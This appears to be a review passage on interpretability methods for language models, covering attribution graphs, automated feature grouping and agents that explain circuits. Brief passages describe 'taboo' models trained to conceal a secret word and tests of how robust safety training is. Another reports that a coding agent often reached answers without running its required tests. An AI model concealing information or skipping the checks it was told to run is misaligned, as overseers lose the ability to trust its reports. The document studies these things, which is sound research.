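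Ameisen and colleagues give another reason to expect such features. A feature adds up its weighted inputs and is active only if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature could take two numbers as input and detect every pair that adds up to 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to exceed the threshold. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same numbers in the same positions, so their two totals would have the same sum as the totals for the first two pairs. At least one of them would therefore exceed the threshold too, and the feature would be active for a pair that doesn't add up to 5. The computation needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

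This argument applies to the model's own neurons as well as to transcoders, so the lookup features may partly reflect what the model really does. Ameisen and colleagues regard the geometric account as complementary. They also found some important features that the trigonometric account doesn't describe, such as one for numbers beginning with 95.

This kind of failure is easy to miss because the graph for 36 + 59 can have few errors, make sense to a reader and pass most steering tests. The problem appears only when one asks how the model adds numbers in general. To answer that, researchers would have to compare many graphs or train a different kind of replacement model.

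### Tracing attention as well

Of these causes, attention has received the most direct attempts at a solution. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain where Haiku attends. Before an attention head moves information to one position from another, it computes a score for the pair:

score = xᵀ W y

Here x is the residual stream at the receiving position, y is the residual stream at the supplying position, and W is a matrix fixed for each head. Kamath and colleagues write both x and y as sums of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. The pairs with the largest terms are the ones that made the head attend.

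The researcher also needs to know which attention heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can span many layers, and the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. However, effects through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for very small changes to the prompt. They had also tried two methods that re-express the attention layers, but these accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

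Kamath and colleagues' method recovers much of what was missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph. Early in the text, some heads move information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and so copy "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' inputs, Haiku predicted common aunt names instead. They had to do this on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

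On the question about the Second World War, the relevant heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on option B, 1945. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by weakening the feature on B and adding it to A or C. But when they tried to trace how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The features at "banana" are similar whether or not the colour fits, so a graph that doesn't separate the heads can't show why the answers differ. Replacing "yellow"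 with "red" in the heads' input changed Haiku's answer from yes to no.

These are individual case studies, so we can't tell how far the method would raise the one-quarter success rate. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later applied it to a larger set of prompts, 129 multiple-choice questions. It traced a drop in accuracy on them to attention and reversed most of the drop by steering a single feature, though some error components remained unexplained.

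Another approach replaces attention layers with simpler units, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes such units, called Lorsa. In a two-layer model that combined them with transcoders, the graph showed a complete circuit for induction, the kind of copying in the "Aunt Sally" example. The model was too weak to show much else of interest. OpenMOSS introduced "complete replacement models", which combine Lorsa units with transcoders, on 12 February 2026, according to its software page *Llamascopium*. Lin and colleagues used these models for the attention graphs they added to Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B. However, replacing both kinds of layer creates two sources of error, and Kamath and colleagues' experience suggests that this could be a serious problem.

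Retraining the model can also simplify its graphs. After the retraining described in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, GPT-2 needed on average 16 times fewer token pairs to account for 90 per cent of the attribution through attention, and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the simpler graphs explain the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues wrote in *HeadVis* (May 2026) that researchers still didn't know how to break down attention layers as well as transcoders break down MLP layers. Each Lorsa unit can write only one pattern to the residual stream, so a single behaviour such as copying may be split among many units. The rule that determines where a unit attends can also be as complicated as in an ordinary head.

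One prompt can also give a misleading picture of what a head does across a wide range of text. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that chooses the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seems to have a broader role in picking out relevant earlier content. Another head connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs on individual examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested every year in that range, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

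## Can features be grouped and named without a person?

For short factual prompts, software can now largely group and name features without a person. It can sort the features of an attribution graph into supernodes and name them within minutes, and its groups are as good as handmade ones on several measures. Its names are much less useful for arithmetic, and a person still has to follow the paths between the groups and work out an explanation.

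Grouping requires a decision about what makes two features similar. They may be active on the same texts, promote the same tokens, or respond to the same words in the prompt, and features that are similar in one of these ways can differ in another. Three pipelines use different evidence of similarity. Probe prompting compares how features respond to related prompts. ADAG compares what drives each unit and which outputs it promotes. Patel and colleagues' pipeline compares written descriptions of the features.

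### Grouping by responses to related prompts

Probe prompting identifies a feature's role by checking which words it is most active on as the sentence changes. A feature that represents Texas should be most active on "Texas" wherever the word appears. A feature that promotes the next word should be most active on words such as "is", which often come just before an answer. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) introduced the method and tested it on five prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) followed with about 45,000 steering runs on four families of factual prompts.

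For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the pipeline requests a graph from Neuronpedia and keeps the most influential features, of which there are 1,182 with Gemma-2-2B and cross-layer transcoders. A language model then proposes concepts that matter to the prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. The probes for a similar prompt about Wilmington included "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". The Dallas probes are presumably similar statements about Texas and Austin.

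Next, the software runs each probe through the model and records how active each feature is on each token. It notes where the feature peaks, and whether that token is a content word, such as "Texas", or a function word, such as "is", "the" or "of". It also measures how concentrated the activity is:

sparsity = (peak activation − mean activation) / peak activation

A feature active on only one token of a long probe scores close to 1, and one equally active on every token scores 0.

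Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles. The thresholds below are from the 2025 version:

| Role | Main rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word in at least 80 per cent of probes | Active on "iPhone" and almost nothing else |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Active on "Edward", "Hopper" and the painting title "Nighthawks" |
| Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 | Active throughout sentences about states and capitals |
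| Say X | At least half of its peaks are on function words, and it is in layer 7 or later | Active on "is" and "the", most strongly just before "capital" |

The software names a dictionary or concept feature after the content word on which it peaks most strongly. It names a "say X" feature after the nearest content word within seven tokens of its peak, searching forwards from "is" and backwards from "of". For example, a feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

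The names can fit the prompt better than a general description because they come from the probes. Neuronpedia's automatic label for one feature was "AssemblyCulture", while probe prompting produced the name "(texas) related". The text that activates the feature most is a Texas government document.

However, the rules rely on a list of function words. When Birardi used the English list on a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the pipeline found no valid groups. Adding French words fixed this. The software also keeps only the first token of a name that spans several, so "New York" would become "New".

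When Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main thresholds by 10 per cent, at most 1.5 per cent of features changed role. But when they clustered the same measurements without the rules, the best number of clusters was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the method, so the four roles are a coarse summary.

Another check is whether the pipeline puts a feature that appears in two graphs into comparable groups. It put such features into unrelated groups in 7 per cent of cases for prompts about US states and 40 per cent for prompts about books. Birardi and Paulo attribute the higher rate to the difficulty of matching literary names.

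### The Dallas subgraph compared with the human one

The pipeline sorted 458 of the 1,182 Dallas features into eight supernodes. This subgraph scores higher than the one that people labelled on Neuronpedia:

| Dallas subgraph | Features | Supernodes | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 22 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

One would expect higher scores with more than 20 times as many features. The comparison may also mix two kinds of transcoder. The public human-labelled graph uses per-layer transcoders, which usually have lower replacement scores than the cross-layer transcoders Birardi and Paulo used.

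The number of groups matters more to a reader than the number of features, and eight groups take little more effort to read than five. But each automatic group contains 57 features on average, and probably nobody has looked at most of those features.

A steering test better shows whether the names are right. For each of the other 49 states, Birardi and Paulo took a prompt about a city in that state and suppressed the features the pipeline grouped for that prompt. They then amplified groups from the Dallas graph, which should make the model answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones.

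The two results are almost equal, but the human groups needed far fewer features. On average, each run amplified 4 features with the human groups and about 97 with the automatic ones, and the human groups worked at about half the strength. The annotators had apparently found a few features that are enough to redirect the model. The pipeline supplied the suppressed features in both cases, so the runs with human groups were also partly automatic. No human-labelled graphs exist for the other 49 prompts.

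### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo ran similar swaps within each of their four families of prompts. For example, they tried to turn a prompt about Colorado Springs into one about Detroit, so that the answer would change from "Denver" to "Lansing". Each prompt has features for the item it names (the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). By default, Birardi and Paulo steered all three and amplified the new features to 20 times their activation. They also tried every smaller combination and, where a swap failed, other strengths.

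The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer:

| Prompt family | Pairs | All three, default strength | Best single combination, default strength | Best combination and strength for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, state, capital | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% |
| Character, book, author | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Product, company, founder | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
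| Painting, painter, first name | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% |

The last column is the most favourable because it counts a pair as a success if any of the combinations and strengths worked. It shows the best the groups can do, not how often a researcher's first attempt would succeed. Still, randomly chosen features succeeded in at most 8 per cent of pairs in any family, even with a search over strengths, so the groups clearly carry information.

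Steering fewer features often worked better. For US states, changing only the state and capital features succeeded in 43.6 per cent of pairs, and adding the city features reduced this to about 31 per cent. For books, adding the character features reduced the success rate from 67 to about 6 per cent. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the city and character features represent what the model reads, not what it should produce. Sorting features by role has a practical advantage here, because an unsorted list of influential features would not show which ones to leave out.

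The test for success was lenient. An output passed if one of the answer's longer words appeared in roughly the first ten generated tokens, or if the first token was part of the answer. One painting swap, which Birardi and Paulo call a hit "in name only", counted as a success even though the model still favoured "Georges" over the intended "Claude".

Birardi and Paulo report in their abstract that the groups had the predicted steering behaviour in all four families. This overstates the result for paintings, where the best single combination worked in only 6 of 90 pairs. They do describe the painting results as weak, and point out that a first name such as "Claude" has many meanings unrelated to painting and that these graphs had the highest share of error nodes.

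Some feature labels looked reasonable on a graph, and only failed steering experiments showed that they were too broad or slightly wrong. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, Birardi and Paulo amplified the "company" features. The model should have named Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, but it favoured "Rift", the name of the company's headset, so these features seem to represent the product instead. In another swap, features labelled "Kansas" led the model to name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

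### Grouping by causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units by what drives them and how they affect the output. Their units are the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they trace with the method from their earlier work, but the pipeline can also use other units.

They argue that the usual evidence about a feature is too local, because its example texts and promoted tokens can miss the influence of distant words. To check this, they sampled 128 neurons from every layer. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

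For the Dallas example, the prompt is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" followed by the start of a reply, "Answer:". ADAG traces backwards from the five most likely next tokens and keeps each neuron that contributes at least 0.5 per cent of their combined score. It then gives each neuron an attribution profile, which consists of two lists:

- The input list shows how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation.
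- The output list shows how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token.

A neuron that helps the model link "Dallas" to "Austin" would have a high value for "Dallas" in its input list and for "Austin" in its output list.

ADAG compares neurons across a whole set of questions about state capitals. The similarity of two neurons i and j is

similarity(i, j) = average over prompts of 2ab / (a + b)

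where a is the cosine similarity of their input lists and b that of their output lists. Negative values of a and b count as zero, and so does the whole term if both are zero. The average covers only the prompts whose graphs contain both neurons.

The expression 2ab / (a + b) is the harmonic mean of a and b, which is high only if both are high. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words (a = 0.9) but have quite different effects (b = 0.1). Their average would be 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.18. If b were negative, the score would be zero. This is useful because Arora and colleagues often saw neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. Putting such neurons in one group would dilute the effect of steering the group.

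Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between groups. A person has to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals questions. Almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with about 10 per cent of pairs when the groups were made with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

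### Writing and scoring the descriptions

ADAG describes each group's inputs and outputs separately. For the inputs, one language model is given the prompts with the most important tokens marked and writes several candidate descriptions. A second model is given only a description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts how much each token matters. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the actual values. It does the same for the outputs, which are the group's effects on likely next tokens. Another model then condenses the two descriptions into a short label.

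To compare this with human work, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had previously put together by hand for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same information that the model received, and the same scoring model judged both:

| Descriptions of | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (mean of eight groups) | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs (mean of eight groups) | 0.648 | 0.812 |

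The model was as good as the expert at describing inputs and clearly better at describing outputs. But the model's score is the best of 20 attempts for each group, which gave it an advantage. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues found that increasing the attempts from 5 to 20 raised the scores substantially. The results also vary between groups. For the inputs of "say Austin", the expert scored 0.665 and the model 0.437.

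This comparison tests only the descriptions, because people had already formed the groups. Arora and colleagues also ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions and then set each group's neurons to zero:

| Group set to zero | Most likely answers to the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
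| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4% |

The group labeled "not" suppresses certain answers, so it makes sense that "Austin" became slightly more likely without it. The other two changes also fit the labels, and most of the remaining groups had little effect. The results resemble those of Lin's test on Neuronpedia, where suppressing the "capital" supernode made Gemma answer "Texas".

Arora and colleagues conclude that ADAG matches their earlier findings without a person in the loop. It does find the two main roles, but it loses the separation between Dallas and Texas that the hand-made groups had. In the automatic results for the Dallas question, the only group with either name in its label is "Dallas Texas". The groups therefore don't show that the model first gets from the city to the state, which is the main point of the example.

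The results for another state are also less clear. Setting the group "Los Angeles California" to zero left the probability of "Sacramento" at 89 per cent, only slightly below the 93 or 94 per cent for most other groups. The label may still be right, but the model could answer the question almost as well without that group.

Labels also vary between lists. Group 39 is "small state names" in one and "Delaware Wyoming" in another. For the larger model Qwen3 32B, ADAG labelled one group "Sacramento S-capitals". Setting that group to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent, so its role must be much broader than its label. Arora and colleagues describe it as a general group for capitals, but a reader who saw only the label would probably have ignored it on the Dallas question.

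They have also applied ADAG to a less familiar problem, and found groups of neurons that influence whether Llama gives harmful medical advice.

### Grouping by written descriptions

Patel and colleagues look for the simplest method that works. They have GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. They use Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders. A heavily pruned graph of the Dallas prompt has 42 features.

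For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five texts on which the feature is active and the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. It returns a label of up to five words and a short explanation. Feature labels for the Dallas prompt include "Texas (state)", "Dallas (city)", "say capital city" and "capital (economics)".

GPT-5 mini then groups the features in three stages. It also sees the original prompt and the model's three most likely answers:

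1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and sorts the features into them.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly to existing groups. The heavily pruned Dallas graph has too few features to need this stage.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing on this prompt, moves misplaced features and removes irrelevant groups.

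Detailed instructions cover many of the judgements a human reader makes. A group that promotes a concept must stay separate from a group that represents it, so "say Texas" and "Texas" can't merge. Features for grammar and punctuation usually remain ungrouped. On the Dallas prompt, groups for neighbouring southern states may merge, but Texas should keep its own group.

Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents if it has 40 to 80 features and 60 cents if it has about 585, so 1,000 graphs would cost about $50 to $600.

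The annotators of the Dallas graph treated one Texas feature differently at two positions in the prompt. The pipeline can't do this because it doesn't take into account where a feature is active.

### Fifteen graphs that people had annotated

Patel and colleagues used two tests to compare their groups with those in the 15 annotated example graphs that come with the circuit-tracer library. In feature detection, a language model is given a description of a group and has to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to it. In text detection, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

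| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups did much better on feature detection, but this test favours them. The pipeline forms its groups by comparing feature descriptions, and the test then checks whether those same descriptions fit together. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their place in the graph. Text detection is fairer because it uses actual texts, and on that test the human and automatic groups scored about the same. The scores were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the human groups were very slightly ahead on text detection.

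A language model wrote a new description for every group, including the human-made ones, so neither test measures how good the human names are. The tests show that the members of both kinds of group have something in common, but not that the groups contain what a reader needs to know.

In some graphs, the automatic names are more specific than the human annotators' names. For a French prompt about which season follows spring, the annotators used a general group for seasons and times of year. The pipeline produced a group called "say summer", which names the answer.

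### One hundred capitals

For the second test, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, each with a known intermediate step. Fifty were about US states and 50 about countries. They checked whether the pipeline produced a group for the state or country that connects the city to the capital. It did so for 97 prompts. In two of the remaining three graphs, the pipeline missed a relevant feature, and the third graph contained none.

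Patel and colleagues used steering to confirm that these groups affect the model's answers. Setting a group's features to zero generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them generally made it more likely. This was true both for prompts the model had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong.

The result is impressive, but the test checks only whether one expected group is present. It doesn't check whether the other groups are right or whether a reader could tell which group is the intermediate step. GPT-5 mini is also given the prompt and the likely answers, so it could infer from "Dallas" and "Austin" that Texas is involved without using the features.

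Patel and colleagues instruct the model to take names only from the feature descriptions. In the one graph without a suitable feature, the model did not invent the missing group. That is reassuring, but one case can't rule out that expectations influenced the names elsewhere. Probe prompting has the same weakness, because a language model proposes the concepts from the prompt.

The instructions may also suit this task especially well. They use "say California" as an example of a good name and advise keeping groups for neighbouring states. Someone writing instructions for computer code or legal texts would need different examples, and might not know in advance which ones would help.

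On the same 100 prompts, the pipeline grouped 60 per cent of transcoder features but only 22 per cent of neurons. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. Another reason may be that they kept about 150 neurons per graph but only about 45 features, so more of the neurons probably had little influence.

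### Coherent groups that explain little

A more serious problem appeared when Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts. They wanted to see whether its groups of features would show anything in Gemma like the parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add.

They didn't. A language model sorted the names of all 1,885 groups by type:

| What the name refers to | Groups | Share |
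|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

For the 60 + 90 prompt, for example, the names refer to particular digits or to general contexts such as years and currency. A reader can learn from them that the prompt contains numbers, but not how the model adds them.

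Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87 per cent on feature detection and 70 per cent on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. This also limits what their comparison with human groups can show. A person would need to look at the names, or test them, to notice that something important is missing.

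ADAG named groups better on a similar task, though it used a different model and grouped neurons. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums in their set in about six hours on four GPUs, and divided the neurons into 256 groups. For 18 + 24, the groups include "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums". These names at least describe properties of a sum that could help the model find the answer.

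The difference probably comes from the evidence each pipeline uses. A feature for sums near 42 may be active on web pages full of dates, prices and measurements, and five excerpts from such pages are unlikely to reveal what it does when the model adds numbers. Comparing thousands of sums makes the pattern much easier to see and also shows where a name is incomplete. For example, the group "sums near 42" was also active for sums near 140.

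However, better names did not confirm the explanation. When Arora and colleagues zeroed or doubled each group for 18 + 24, the model's top answer remained 42 every time. Several groups may do overlapping work, so that changing one isn't enough to change the answer.

### What is left for people to do

None of the pipelines works without human decisions, but they need them at different points:

| | Probe prompting | ADAG | Direct annotation |
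|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a unit | Responses to four or five related prompts | Causes and effects across a set of prompts | Example texts and promoted tokens |
| Grouping | Fixed rules | Clustering algorithm | Language model |
| Naming | A word from the probes | Language models | Language model |
| Human decisions beforehand | Thresholds and lists of function words | A set of similar prompts and the number of groups | Detailed instructions |
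| Human decisions for a new graph | Reviewing the proposed concepts and probes | None if it belongs to an existing set | None |

Direct annotation is the easiest method to use on an unfamiliar prompt, because it needs neither probes nor a set of similar prompts. But its groups are the hardest to explain. If a feature seems misplaced, the user can only rewrite the instructions and hope that the language model follows them, whereas with probe prompting the user can find the rule that put the feature there and change it.

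ADAG best suits someone studying one kind of task in depth. It compares neurons across many prompts, so its groups can be useful for all of them, but the graph for a single prompt also contains weak groups that mainly concern other prompts. The results for the Dallas question include the groups "Las Vegas Nevada", "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids", and removing any of these hardly changed the answer.

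Whichever method they use, people still have to decide which paths matter, turn them into a hypothesis and choose a test. Birardi estimated that probe prompting shortens the initial analysis from about two hours to 10–20 minutes. That estimate covers running the software and producing labelled groups, but not checking the labels or explaining how the groups work together, so the total saving must be smaller.

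### The same few prompts

The evidence that these pipelines work comes mostly from a small set of tasks that people already understood. All three used questions about capitals. The other task families in Birardi and Paulo's study have the same form, in which the model goes from one item to a second and then to a third. Some of Patel and colleagues' 15 human-annotated graphs cover the same question. Three are about Michael Jordan's sport, in English, French and Spanish, and two are about the season after spring.

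A fourth approach has the same limitation. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each feature by the model's internal states at the tokens where it is most active. They calculate how far these states would have to move to turn one feature's set into another's, and group features that are close together. On the Dallas prompt, this gives groups similar to the human ones on Neuronpedia. For a rhyming couplet that ends in "rabbit", they had no public human grouping to compare with theirs.

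Familiar prompts are a sensible place to start testing automated grouping and naming, because researchers can check the answer. But a language model can also guess good names most easily on these prompts, and researchers know which mistakes to look for. Longer texts, computer code and unexplained failures offer neither advantage, and no comparable tests of grouping on them exist yet.

The best-known example was unusually favourable, even among questions about capitals. Birardi's 2025 study measured how well features carried over from the Dallas prompt to one about Oakland. Birardi and Paulo later compared graphs for all 50 states and found that this pair was more consistent than about 93 per cent of the others. The averages across all pairs were 10 to 15 percentage points lower than the original figures.

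## Can AI agents question a graph and test their own hypotheses?

AI agents can do both to some extent. They can follow the connections in a graph to answer a question, propose what a part of a model does, and write code to test the idea. They propose sensible explanations but often test them badly or not at all.

An agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to run code or look up a feature, and that chooses its next step based on what it has found so far. The pipelines of Patel and colleagues and Arora and colleagues follow the same sequence of steps on every graph. An agent could instead read a graph much as people do. In the Dallas graph, it could start at "Austin" and look up only the nodes with the strongest edges into it. If one of them was a Texas feature, the agent could suppress it and see whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the agent could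 look for another route and revise its account.

### Asking a question in plain language

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest to automating this whole process. A user asks a question about a model, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?", and several agents answer it by following connections through the attribution graph one at a time.

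The agents are ordinary language models without extra training. For each kind of task, someone writes a "skill", which combines a plain-language prompt with the tools the task requires, such as one for steering features. Adapting the system to a new task therefore takes a new prompt and perhaps new tools.

Tan and colleagues tested it on three tasks related to safety. In the first, the agents look for spurious features that a probe relies on. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's internal activity. For example, a probe for medical advice might respond to formal language instead, because most of its medical training texts were formal.

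To find such a shortcut, one needs a graph that ends at the probe's score instead of an output token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes one way to build it. The score is

S = θᵀx

where x is the residual stream at some layer and θ is the direction that the probe associates with the concept. A token's score also depends linearly on the residual stream once the normalisation is frozen, so the rest of the method can stay the same. In the invented example, strong edges from features for formal language to the probe's score would reveal the shortcut.

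The second task uses "taboo" models, which researchers usually train to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Asking such a model for the word doesn't work, but features related to the word may still appear in its graphs. The third task concerns the robustness of safety training.

According to the abstract, Circuit Oracle did as well as or better on all three tasks than specialised methods that don't use attribution graphs. This is useful for anyone who would rather not build a separate method for each question. It is weaker evidence that the graphs themselves help, because the abstract doesn't separate ties from wins, and in a tie the specialised method did just as well without a graph. A more direct test would give the same agents the same questions with and without the graph. The comparison is also with other software, so it doesn't show whether the agents read graphs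 as well as the experts whose time they are meant to save.

### Finding a circuit and explaining it

A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Finding a circuit means identifying its parts, and explaining it means working out what each part does. Software has been able to find circuits for years, but people still do most of the explaining.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) automates the search for circuits but not their explanation. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a small network to find circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, joined by about 32,000 edges. For each behaviour, an existing method picks the 3,000 most promising edges. The network then removes edges, either up to 30 at a time or all those leaving one component, and determines when to stop.

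After each cut, the software runs the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour. Along every removed edge, it substitutes the activity from a similar prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour. It then calculates how well the remaining circuit preserves the original prediction:

faithfulness = 1 − KL / KL₀

Here KL measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, and KL₀ is the same measure with every edge cut. A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. The network receives a reward for each edge it removes, but a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

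Khadka trained the network on four variants of each of three behaviours, then tested it on seven others. Earlier researchers had identified 44 important components across six of these, and the network's circuits included 42. But the circuits were large, with 480 to 1,175 edges, which makes it easier to include the right components. A little extra training on each new behaviour made the circuits smaller and more faithful. For the prompt "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is", the circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290 and its faithfulness rose from 0.83 to 0.92. A separate search for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits with less computation.

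Even a perfect result would be only a list of edges. For the prompt about statements A and B, the list wouldn't show which head responds to "matches" or what information that head passes on. Khadka writes that MechRL automates "the search alone, not the interpretation". Tan, Lampert and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* with a different kind of network, which they train on several models and tasks.

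The circuit-tracer library already does most of the searching when it computes and prunes an attribution graph. People spend their time explaining the graph, so a better search would save them little time unless it also produced graphs that are easier to understand.

### Explaining a circuit that someone has already found

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation step separately in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They gave agents 84 circuits and asked them what each component does and what task the whole circuit performs.

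Nobody knows for certain what the parts of an ordinary language model do, so the study used small networks that other researchers had built from short computer programs. A compiler turns each program into a network, and further training then makes its weights look more like those of an ordinary model while keeping each step of the program in a known place. The programs do tasks such as counting, sorting or matching items. The circuits have 163 components in total, or about two each.

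These components are whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the agents had no attribution graph to explore. The study therefore tests the reasoning an agent would need to explain a graph, but not its ability to navigate one.

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE, which examines one component at a time in three stages:

1. **Observation.** The agent plans what to measure, then writes and runs code to record the component's activity on different inputs.
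2. **Hypothesis.** It proposes what the component does, based on these observations and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs.
3. **Test.** It plans an experiment that changes the component's activity, states which results would support or refute the hypothesis, and runs it.

If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in total. After going through every component, it gives each one a role from a list of five and a short description. It also describes the overall task.

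One of the networks calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the input "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An agent observed that the first MLP layer's output differed in size between "x" and other letters, and guessed that the layer detects "x". To test this, it planned to swap the layer's activity between positions with and without an "x". The network's output changed as if the letters themselves had been swapped, as the hypothesis predicted.

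Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role for the component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
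| Quality of the test plan (0 to 2, for 17 components) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The scores for roles overstate how well the agents identified them. Judging by the number of components of each type, every attention head in the benchmark seems to have one of two roles, and every MLP layer one of the other three. If so, an agent could score 64 per cent by always choosing the most common role for each type. The best agent scored 79 per cent, and the weakest scored barely above 64 per cent.

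The written descriptions are a harder test, and the best two agents scored just under 0.6 on them. Two language models marked each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower mark to make the scoring strict. Human raters mostly agreed with these marks on a sample of the descriptions.

The task scores are hard to interpret because an agent can sometimes guess the task from the five examples without studying the network. Khan and colleagues saw this when they gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any stages. It identified the task about 77 per cent of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same language model. But it ran an experiment that changed the network's activity in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it never loaded the network.

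Claude Code did worse than HyVE on the roles and descriptions of individual components. So a researcher who wants an agent to test its explanations should require those tests and check that the agent ran them, because it can reach a correct answer without them.

### Where the tests go wrong

For 17 components, Khan and colleagues checked by hand where the agents' reasoning failed. The hypotheses from the three proprietary models almost always followed from the agent's observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2, and the problems arose in later steps.

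Some experiments tested only part of the hypothesis. One network labels words such as "offer" and "free" as spam. An agent guessed that the first MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but the layer checks each word separately. The agent planned to replace the layer's activity at the spam words and set one neuron to its average. A drop in the network's performance would show that the layer matters, but not that it combines information from earlier words, so the wrong explanation could have passed the test. The Dallas hypothesis could be tested more strictly because it also predicted that the model would still name a capital without its Texas features.

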